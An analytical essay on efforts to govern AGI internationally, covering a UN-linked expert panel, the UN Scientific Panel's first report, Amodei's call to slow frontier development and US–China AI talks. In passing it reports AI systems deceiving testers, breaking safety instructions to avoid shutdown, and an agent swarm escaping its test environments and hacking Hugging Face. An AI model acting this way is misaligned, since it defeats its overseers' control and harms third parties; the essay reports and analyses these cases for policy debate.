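The panel's members began meeting online in January 2025 and finished an interim report by early April. The Millennium Project's interviews and Delphi study had taken sixteen months. A small panel can work this fast because it gathers no new data and only has to agree on a text.

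The Council had largely told the panel what to conclude. It instructed the panel to stress the urgency of AGI, and described a special session of the General Assembly as probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a global dialogue. These instructions appear as an appendix in the Spanish edition of the report, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)*. The panel found the matter urgent and recommended a special session. Its members might well have reached the same conclusions without instructions, but their report can't count as independent confirmation of them.

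Several panel members had already been involved in the campaign. Bengio, Russell and Tallinn were among the 55 contributors to Glenn's 2023 study, and Todorova chairs the Millennium Project's Bulgarian branch. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for that study and now employs Villalobos. Nobody on the panel worked for a leading AI company, although the panel's proposals would affect those companies most.

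The UN's own scientific panel on AI, whose members were chosen differently, gave AGI much less attention. In May 2026, Glenn quoted Bengio, who had gone on to co-chair the panel, as saying that most members worried more about current harms, inequality and the environment, and that there was "pushback against what is more hypothetical" from ordinary academics as well as people with ties to industry. Bengio expected the panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow.

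The nine experts published one text, with no votes or separate opinions, so readers can't tell whether Xue and Tallinn agreed about licensing, for example, or whether someone conceded a point to keep the text short. The Delphi study was more open about disagreement, because the Millennium Project printed hostile comments along with the ratings. Still, it's encouraging that a senior Chinese adviser and several prominent Western researchers could put their names to the same proposals. Their support shows only that such a text is possible, since they acted as individuals and didn't commit Beijing or anyone else.

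### The argument from timing

The panel argues that governments should start setting up institutions now, because the work will take years and AGI may arrive before 2030.

The panel based the first premise on companies' use of AI in their own research and on their enormous spending. In slides from a June 2025 talk, published by The Millennium Project (2025), Glenn also cites "scaling laws" and puts the investment at about ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Scaling laws are regularities in how models improve as developers use more data and computing power. They can help predict the next model's performance on certain measures, but not which score would amount to AGI. The spending reflects investors' hopes, and much of it pays for data centres that also run ordinary products.

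The experts acknowledged disagreement about dates but wrote that all nine thought AGI possible within the decade. This is a weak claim, which is probably why they could all accept it. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 can honestly call it possible. The claim may still be enough to justify preparation if the harm would be very great and preparing would take few resources.

The second premise is harder to reconcile with the panel's own proposals. Glenn's estimate of how long an AGI treaty might take implies that negotiations begun in 2025 would have produced a working system between 2035 and 2045, well after the panel feared AGI would arrive. Climate treaties were also slow. The Kyoto Protocol took effect only in 2005, thirteen years after states adopted the framework convention. The panel wanted immediate action, but it did not rank its proposals by speed or say which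 should come first if there wasn't time for all of them.

### Six risks

dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, a post on David Wood's blog, reproduces the six outcomes that the panel wanted the UN to prevent:

- **Irreversible consequences.** People might lose control of self-improving systems and be unable to regain it.
- **Weapons of mass destruction.** AGI could help states or terrorists build them, and large swarms of autonomous weapons might be a new kind.
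- **Attacks on critical infrastructure.** Criminals could use AGI against power grids, banks or hospitals.
- **Concentration of power.** A few countries or companies could monopolise AGI, causing mass unemployment and perhaps wars over control of it.
- **Existential risks.** AGI might seek power to carry out its own goals, whatever people did to stop it.
- **Loss of benefits.** Mismanagement could cost humanity cures for cancer, an end to poverty and faster scientific discovery.

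The panel gave no probabilities and did not rank the risks. The first and fifth are largely the same danger. More importantly, the remedies can conflict. Restricting who can have AGI, to keep it from terrorists, could leave it with a few companies or states, which is the danger described in the fourth item. The sixth item also counts against a halt such as MIRI's, which would give up those benefits for as long as it lasted.

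As evidence, the panel cited tests in which models had deceived people or recognised that they were being tested. Stronger evidence came a year later, in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Those agents were not AGI by many definitions, so an international body that watched only for AGI might have considered them outside its remit.

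### Five proposals

The panel recommended a special session of the General Assembly to consider four further measures. It did not say who would have to approve them, though this mostly follows from the UN Charter and ordinary treaty law.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would have to approve it | What the panel left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special session | Let all governments debate AGI and the other four proposals | A majority of UN members, or the Security Council | When it would meet and what it would adopt |
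| Global AGI Observatory | Track research and give member states early warnings | The Assembly, which would also have to find the money | How it would get information from companies |
| Certification system | Identify best practices and certify AGI as secure and trustworthy | Governments willing to rely on the certificates | Who would certify, and by what tests |
| Framework convention | Set shared aims, levels of risk and red lines, with protocols to follow | Each state that ratified it | Where each level would begin, and whether military AGI would count |
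| Feasibility study for an agency | Examine whether a body like the IAEA could work for AGI | The Assembly, or any group of states that paid for it | Who would write it, and by when |

The observatory looks like the easiest of these to set up, but it would depend on information that companies guard closely. Because it would report to 193 governments, companies would probably let it publish even less than Anthropic allowed METR to publish. It would also overlap with the UN's scientific panel. The experts wanted the observatory to support that panel but did not say how the two bodies would divide the work.

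The proposed system would verify that AGI itself was aligned with human values, under control and not deceptive, whereas the certification in the Delphi study covered national licensing. The experts also wrote that leading developers had "no viable proposal so far for preventing these risks with high confidence". If that is true, an honest inspector would have to refuse every application, and certification would amount to a moratorium, which the panel did not propose.

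The framework convention would set rules according to risk, with standards and licences at lower levels and joint research facilities for higher-risk AGI. A joint facility might prevent any one country from controlling the most dangerous work, but it raises the same worry about concentrated power as MAGIC. The report does not discuss where each risk level would begin, although most of the difficult bargaining would be over those thresholds.

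The report is inconsistent about the agency. Its list of proposals calls only for a study of whether an agency is feasible, but its conclusion already includes a dedicated agency among the measures that would make AGI more likely to benefit everyone.

### From a study to a law

The UN report was one stage of a longer plan. The European Commission had earlier commissioned Glenn to write *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* to help plan EU research for 2025 to 2027. Such a paper can influence what the EU funds but doesn't lead to legislation by itself. The interviews and the Delphi study came next, followed by attempts to put their findings before the UN.

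The Millennium Project made a submission to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that UN members adopted in September 2024. The Compact provided for the scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The former presidents told Glenn's experts that the Compact and similar efforts had focused on narrower AI and that AGI had not received comparable attention.

Two weeks before states adopted the Compact, 230 people from politics, business and universities had signed The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024). They asked for a special session and a resolution creating a "committee of the willing", in which interested states would draft a UN convention on AI, with one part covering narrow AI and the other AGI. An agency might follow. Russell supplied a quotation for the announcement four months before he joined the panel that recommended the same session.

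The Council commissioned the panel at its 2024 meeting in Seoul. When the report came out, The Millennium Project announced in *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) that the Assembly's president had received it and that official briefings should follow "in the coming months". At a dinner that September with the new president, Annalena Baerbock, Glenn and Todorova pressed for a special session. In October, Glenn wrote in *Mini Trip Report* (2025) that arrangements were being made to brief member states.

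They were apparently still waiting in March 2026. Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* asked the president's office to distribute the report immediately and brief governments on it. The letter also repeated the call for a special session and asked the UN's scientific panel to set up a working group on AGI. It added organised support but little independent judgement. Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) described the letter as the work of international experts, but 18 of the 43 signatories gave a Club of Rome affiliation. One of the others, Glenn, was endorsing a report by his own panel. The letter's addressees included the scientific panel's co-chairs, one of whom, Bengio, had helped write the report.

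Glenn's next steps, as he listed them for the Council in May 2026, were mostly things for other people to do:

- Member states would request the special session.
- The scientific panel would create an AGI working group, which Bengio said it did not have.
- The Future of Life Institute would draft a UN treaty on AI and AGI under Villalobos.
- A "Committee of the Willing" would prepare a feasibility study for a UN agency.
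- The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, would form a committee to write model legislation for licensing AGI.

The committee of the willing had a smaller role than in 2024, when its task was to draft the convention. A nonprofit would now write the draft, but a government would still have to adopt it as its own.

The IPU plan has the advantage of needing no agreement at the UN. Experts would write a standard law on developing and using AGI, and each parliament could pass, amend or ignore it. This could help small countries without their own specialists. However, the US Congress is not a member of the IPU, and many of the developers that most need regulating are American. The plan has also moved slowly. *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, a set of slides by Glenn from late 2025, records that 70 parliamentary delegations agreed in September 2023 to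 cooperate on AGI regulation. Nearly three years after that agreement, Glenn was still proposing a draft resolution to form a committee.

The same slides urged readers to write to their foreign ministers and parliamentary leaders, and to "get all this done in three years", that is, by late 2028. Glenn estimates that AGI able to rewrite its own code will arrive between 2028 and 2031, so even this ambitious schedule would barely be fast enough.

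### Whether any state has asked for a special session

No member state is known to have requested a special session on AGI by December 2026. In May, a special session was still an item for discussion on Glenn's list. After the Assembly's opening week that September, the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, found AI diplomacy under way in coalitions of like-minded states, in a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents, and in the UN's new processes for all members.

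Both open letters went to the Assembly's president, who cannot call a special session alone. Under the Charter, the Secretary-General must convene one if the Security Council or a majority of members requests it. A single government can start the process by asking the Secretary-General to poll the others, and the session takes place if at least 97 of the 193 members agree within 30 days. Opposition from the United States and China would not be enough to block it.

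Wood wrote in 2025 that he doubted the Assembly would ever pay enough attention to AGI, and the panel likewise put raising leaders' awareness first. Leaders no longer lack awareness of AI in general. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements to the Assembly in September 2026, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Support from three-quarters of those 128 delegations would be about enough to call a special session. The obstacle now seems to be that governments disagree about what to do, or think the UN's existing meetings are sufficient. At the Security Council that month, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A special session could go ahead without American support, but its recommendations would do little to restrain American companies.

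### The call for red lines

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, a narrower request than a full system of AGI governance. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* describes these as bans on uses of AI that are too dangerous under any circumstances. The organisers' examples included giving AI command of nuclear arsenals or lethal autonomous weapons, and using it for mass surveillance, cyberattacks or impersonating people.

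The red lines campaign overlapped with Glenn's panel in both people and proposals. Bengio signed the call, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*. iHLS's *Global Initiative Calls for International Agreement on AI ‘Red Lines’ by 2026* lists the organisers as the French safety group CeSIA, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell directs. The panel had also wanted red lines in its framework convention.

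Red lines avoid some of the problems with an AGI treaty. Governments can ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons without agreeing on a definition of AGI or waiting until AGI exists. They would still have to agree on where each line lies and how to verify that others comply. A ban on cyberattacks, for example, would constrain intelligence agencies that would not want inspectors to see their work.

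By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had not reached the agreement, though they and the companies had taken smaller steps. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. The 21 countries are about a ninth of the UN's members, and their call did not itself adopt any rules.

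*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November and promised shutdown mechanisms. An off-switch had been the most popular rule in the Delphi study. But CeSIA, which had helped organise the red-lines campaign, objected that the Paris Call "lacks teeth". Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General urged countries to establish AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That would move the target to late 2027.

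## What the United Nations' own bodies have done

Glenn's nine experts reported to former Assembly presidents, who could only pass the advice on. Meanwhile, the UN's member states created a scientific panel and an annual conference to deal with AI. Both have the official standing that Glenn's group lacked, but neither has any power over companies or governments.

### The advisory body and the idea of an agency

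In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), counted which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 countries had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group.

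Most of the advisory body's seven recommendations respond to this imbalance. The body proposed a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue and an exchange for technical standards. A network of training centres, a global fund and a framework for sharing training data would help poorer countries use and build AI. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six proposals.

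None of these would let the UN license, inspect or stop an AI project. The advisory body treated an international AI agency as a possibility for later. If the risks became more acute, its members wrote, AI might need "harder functions" such as monitoring, verification and enforcement. They named no event or measurement in their summary of this argument that would show when those functions were needed. Since then, a swarm of AI agents has hacked another company and the US government has cut foreigners off from two frontier models. Supporters and opponents of an agency could both cite the report when arguing over whether the risks are now acute enough.

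### What resolution 79/325 allows

In September 2024, states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create the panel and the dialogue, but they took another eleven months to settle the terms. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, set up both bodies. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, so no government had to record a position on it.

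The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The Panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members may therefore describe a danger and the tools for dealing with it, but they aren't supposed to tell governments which to use.

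The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. Its co-chairs, two ambassadors in the first year, write a summary of each meeting. The co-chairs of the second meeting must also consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. This consultation is the closest thing to a negotiation in the resolution, and its result will only be used in further discussions.

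Neither body can make rules, enter a data centre or require a company to answer a question. States also gave them less than the advisory body had wanted:

| | Advisory body, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reports | Yearly, with quarterly digests and special reports on new risks | Yearly, with briefs on particular themes if the Panel sees a need |
| Policy dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
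| Serious AI incidents | Governments would report them voluntarily at the dialogue | No provision |
| Staff | A new AI office | Existing UN resources, plus voluntary contributions |

The resolution also excludes military AI. This makes agreement easier, but it prevents the Panel from examining one of the areas where AGI might first appear. Some participants in the Millennium Project's Delphi study had worried that a civilian agency would have this gap.

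### The Panel's first report

Guterres announced in February 2026 that the Assembly had confirmed the 40 members, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). They come from 37 countries. The United States and China hold four of the 40 seats, two each, although their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who had also served on Glenn's panel, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

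The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), prepared in less than five months for the first Dialogue, was published on 1 July. The Panel warned that the gap between AI's fast-growing abilities and the available ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its first example was AI giving novices the skill to attack computer systems, manipulate markets or misuse biotechnology. The Panel also reported that developers have no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and giving misleading results.

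In its chapter on AI agents, the Panel wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give these systems more freedom to act. It also described a feedback loop in which developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress. The Panel thought faster progress would make it harder for people to keep control of systems that might eventually outsmart them.

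The Panel gave no probabilities or dates for any of this. It accepted that AI is lowering the expertise needed for an attack with biological weapons, but listed the size of the danger among the questions that science can't yet answer. Bengio went further in a United Nations (2026) press release, where he warned that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm "on its own". The Panel's 40 members agreed only to the narrower statement that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

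Some of the Panel's evidence was already old. In one test it cited, AI agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The Panel noted that models had improved since then and told readers to treat such results as a minimum. Its first full report is due in 2027, but yearly reports will always include some outdated evidence because the technology changes every few months.

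### Did the Panel avoid the question of AGI?

The Panel mentioned AGI only in passing, in a list of names that people have used for AI over the years. This fits Bengio's remark, which Glenn reported in May 2026, that the Panel had no working group on AGI. The remark was accurate. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, records Bengio listing the seven working groups for the Assembly on 19 June:

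- advances in AI science
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management and reliability

Misalignment went to the fourth group, which also had to cover energy use and electronic waste.

The Panel's July report gives loss of control its own paragraph and connects it directly with deception by AI, although Bengio had predicted that the Panel would leave it out. The members may have changed their minds in the last weeks of drafting, or Bengio may have been too pessimistic about an unfinished draft.

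There probably was some resistance to hypothetical risks, as Bengio had said. Ressa told the Assembly that contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That instruction is awkward because readers can't tell how much more concerned the members really are. The Panel is supposed to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and governments would have learned more from a short account of who doubted the loss-of-control scenarios and why.

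Fair Observer wanted Guterres to make AGI the Panel's main focus and to have Bengio start a working group on it. The Panel could start one at any time, since the resolution lets it form working groups as it likes. This might achieve less than campaigners hope, because the Panel's chapter on agents already covered much of what Glenn's experts feared without having to define AGI, a term whose meaning is still disputed. But that chapter is mostly about systems that people already use, and the Panel said little about what governments should expect if AI overtakes human ability in most fields. The briefs it has planned so far are on other subjects, including the environment, child safety and whether existing rules work. The EU suggested nine topics for briefs in June, and neither AGI nor loss of control was among them.

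### Why there are no recommendations

At the launch, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. The question was topical because the US government had restored access to Anthropic's two suspended models the night before. According to a United Nations transcript of the briefing, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Another reporter said that the IPCC had also mostly described the science thirty years ago, that this had not worked, and that many of its experts had since started telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that the IPCC's summaries show what happens when facts and political preferences mix, and that scientists can campaign for policies outside the Panel, as he and Ressa do.

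Governments find the IPCC's key documents hard to disown because they approved the wording. No government had to approve the wording of the AI Panel's report, which let 40 strangers finish it in a few months but also makes it easier for governments to ignore.

In practice the Panel sometimes went beyond description. Its members called the shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it "the most urgent governance shift required" and described a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists as a promising option. They were much more reserved about frontier models. They pointed out that developers set their own risk thresholds, which nobody outside verifies, but they did not call for an inspectorate.

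### The case for putting present harms first

Many governments would largely agree with the Panel's priorities. When its co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 mostly developing countries. It asked about access to technology, financing, technology transfer and intellectual property. The Caribbean states talked about climate disasters and tourism as well as safety. The Arab Group stressed every state's sovereign right to set its own AI policy. Brazil called broad access and compatible technical standards an economic necessity for developing nations.

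The harms behind these priorities are serious. The Panel cited a machine translation that told patients they had received intravenous "insecticides" instead of antibiotics. The translation was in Tigrinya, which has seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The Panel also cited an estimate that people had turned images of 1.2 million children in eleven countries into sexualised deepfakes. A health minister can act on a faulty translation tool this year but has almost no influence over what OpenAI trains next.

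The Assembly told the Panel to assess existing research, and researchers can study a faulty machine translation much more easily than a superintelligence that nobody has built. A first report full of speculation might have lost the Panel the support of the governments it most needed to persuade.

The weakness of this argument is that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, a problem the Panel calls the evidence dilemma. Waiting for solid data works well for harms that build up gradually and can be reversed, such as bias in hiring software, but badly for a loss of control that people might be unable to undo.

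The two agendas also overlap. Bengio told reporters that if AI's abilities level off soon, other countries will catch up and the power of today's leaders will shrink, but that if progress keeps accelerating, the gap will widen and AI could become a tool of domination. Even a poor country that cares only about inequality therefore has a strong interest in knowing which is more likely. A government also needs technical staff to judge an AGI treaty or help enforce one, so building up its expertise serves both agendas. The two sides compete mainly for time at the Dialogue, which meets for two days a year.

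### The first Global Dialogue

Nearly 4,000 people attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. They discussed AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe systems, and human rights and oversight. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in more than 1,500 written submissions made beforehand, governments were the only group to put help with building capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. The priority they gave to safety is somewhat encouraging for supporters of an AGI treaty, although only governments can ratify one.

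In remarks opening the meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres called for common minimum standards and risk evaluation methods for the most advanced systems. He asked companies to sign a child safety pledge, which would require independent oversight and child-specific testing before children could use a system. He also reported that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a training network, and promised to send the Assembly proposals for a global fund. The network and the fund both came from the advisory body's list.

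Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the meeting with Egriselda López of El Salvador, hoped for "a sort of San Francisco moment for AI", referring to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. The meeting could not have produced a comparable agreement, because its formal output under the resolution is a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

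Tanner and colleagues report that policy specialists who met privately later that month cautiously welcomed the Dialogue. Several thought the Panel's report had helped the UN move beyond training and access into safety. More than one saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance worldwide. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what would follow from it.

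### The Security Council and the pace of rule-making

Guterres recalled in Geneva that when he raised AI in his first speech to the General Assembly's opening session, in 2017, only two other leaders mentioned it. In September 2026, AI came up in about two-thirds of the speeches. The heads of AI companies also briefed the Security Council that month. Their appearance mattered because the Council, unlike the Assembly, can bind every member state. It did so in 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires all countries to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A similar resolution could oblige every country to license its most powerful AI systems without all 193 member states having to ratify a treaty.

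But any of the five permanent members could veto it, and the United States probably would. Its representative at the Council, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting dialogue turn into global governance. The 21 governments that called for mandatory testing that same month cannot override an American veto.

The talks on autonomous weapons show how long the UN can take when major powers disagree. In 2023 Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, and he later said in Geneva that international law must ban these weapons, which he called "killer robots". *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start drafting rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and states haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had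 proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

If the experts finish on time, the world will have a text on autonomous weapons about 15 years after the talks began. An AGI agreement that took as long, counting from the first Global Dialogue, would arrive in 2041, a decade after the latest date in Glenn's forecast for AGI that can rewrite its own code. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because armies already want autonomous weapons, and states can move quickly after a shock, as they did after Chernobyl. The UN has also moved quickly on AI so far, with only 22 months between the advisory body's final report and the Scientific Panel's first one. But a limit on AGI would require major concessions from the leading states, while creating a panel required almost none.

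Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will inherit the proposed fund and the second Dialogue, which meets in New York in May 2027. The specialists whom Tanner and colleagues describe gave the change of leadership as one reason the way ahead was unclear. They also noted that the Panel has a three-year term, while the Dialogue has a firm mandate for only one more meeting. The Assembly may decide whether to continue either body when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027.

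## What the United States and China have agreed and proposed

Most treaty designs depend on the United States and China because their companies develop nearly all the leading general-purpose models. A limit on training that only these two accepted would stop most work at the frontier, while their race would go on almost unchanged if every other country accepted the limit without them. Both are hard to compel because they have vetoes in the Security Council and home markets large enough to withstand trade penalties. A quarrel between them over tariffs or Taiwan could therefore delay rules for every country.

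### A company head asks for a slower race

On 12 September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

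His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects legal obstacles and wants government support. (Competition law is presumably one of them, since rivals who agree to slow down can look like a cartel.)
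3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Training would continue under this plan, but companies would take longer to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He believes a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Scher and colleagues instead want a halt that could last decades.

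Other company heads responded warmly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing its AI development. Neither man committed his company to a limit. OpenAI had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, but still released it that month.

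Critics doubted Amodei's standing to propose a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved the companies' relative positions would benefit the leader most. The evaluators partly answer this concern, because Anthropic accepted them before its rivals did, but they can only report what they find.

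Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, disputes the part of the essay that matters most for a treaty, its claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he adds, it is unclear why the United States would still control it. If a lead of a few months decides little, Washington could trade some of it for an agreement, but if it decides everything, even a little cheating would be intolerable and verification would have to be nearly perfect.

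*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, made the American position on China more explicit. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first. Beijing could reasonably see this as a request to slow down while it is behind. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for much the same reason.

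### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Twelve days after the first essay, Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. Officials had met beforehand, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the AI talks on 21 September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned talks as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The Biden administration had held one in Geneva in May 2024.

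Each government then published its own summary of the summit. The American summary is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and its passage on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese summary, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists eight outcomes, with AI seventh.

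| | American fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
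| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |

The two accounts match on substance. Both governments promised to talk about risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. They did not promise to limit, test or disclose anything. In the Chinese list, the two militaries would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but that item does not mention AI.

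The wording differs because Trump prefers "super intelligence". He thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, The Korea Times reports. Four days after Xi left, Trump issued an executive order to rename AI across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

An American official who now refers to an "SI incident" may mean a faulty chatbot. Researchers use nearly the same word for a system far beyond human ability, so a reader of the fact sheet could easily conclude that the two countries had begun to negotiate about such systems, or had agreed that they exist. The Chinese list supports neither conclusion. Conversely, if Congress or another government proposed a ban on "superintelligence", opponents could describe it as a ban on every chatbot and spam filter. Negotiators could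 solve the problem by defining the term, but a press release doesn't need a definition, and each government can keep its own word while they are only holding talks.

### What counts as an incident

Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define "incident" for the channel. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what notice each side would give the other. According to Stan, the United States had proposed before the summit that the alerts cover AI incidents that threaten national security.

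A channel limited to grave threats might leave out the most useful warnings, because it would exclude incidents that do little harm. Amodei concedes that the attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, yet it was one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because a near miss can reveal the same fault as a crash.

If AI agents escaped from an American company and shut down a port in southern China, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. An American official could call to explain that it was an accident, which might prevent retaliation, but an official covering up a real attack would say the same thing. The call would be more convincing if it included facts that China could check, such as which computers the agents were using and when the company would shut them down. Companies and intelligence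 agencies might object to sharing these facts, and neither government's summary requires them to.

Either side can also decline to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China refused.

### Shenzhen, chips and copied models

The two sides met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three subjects concerned AI: "minimum guardrails", human involvement in military decisions, and talks on testing methods. Neither government mentioned any of these in what it published about AI in September. It is unclear how much of this has gone beyond officials' remarks into a text that both governments accept. It is also unclear whether the dialogue itself met, as the Korea Times had taken the November date to refer to a meeting between Trump and Xi.

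The clearest precedent is on human involvement. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Extending this to other military decisions would be a larger step and much harder to check, because an officer who approves an AI's targets without reading them still counts as involved. Talks on testing might achieve more. If American and Chinese specialists ran the same test on the same openly available model and got different results, they could find out why without either country revealing a secret. A conditional treaty would need this kind of agreement on test results before its audits could be meaningful.

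On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new US rule on the remote use of chips took effect. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

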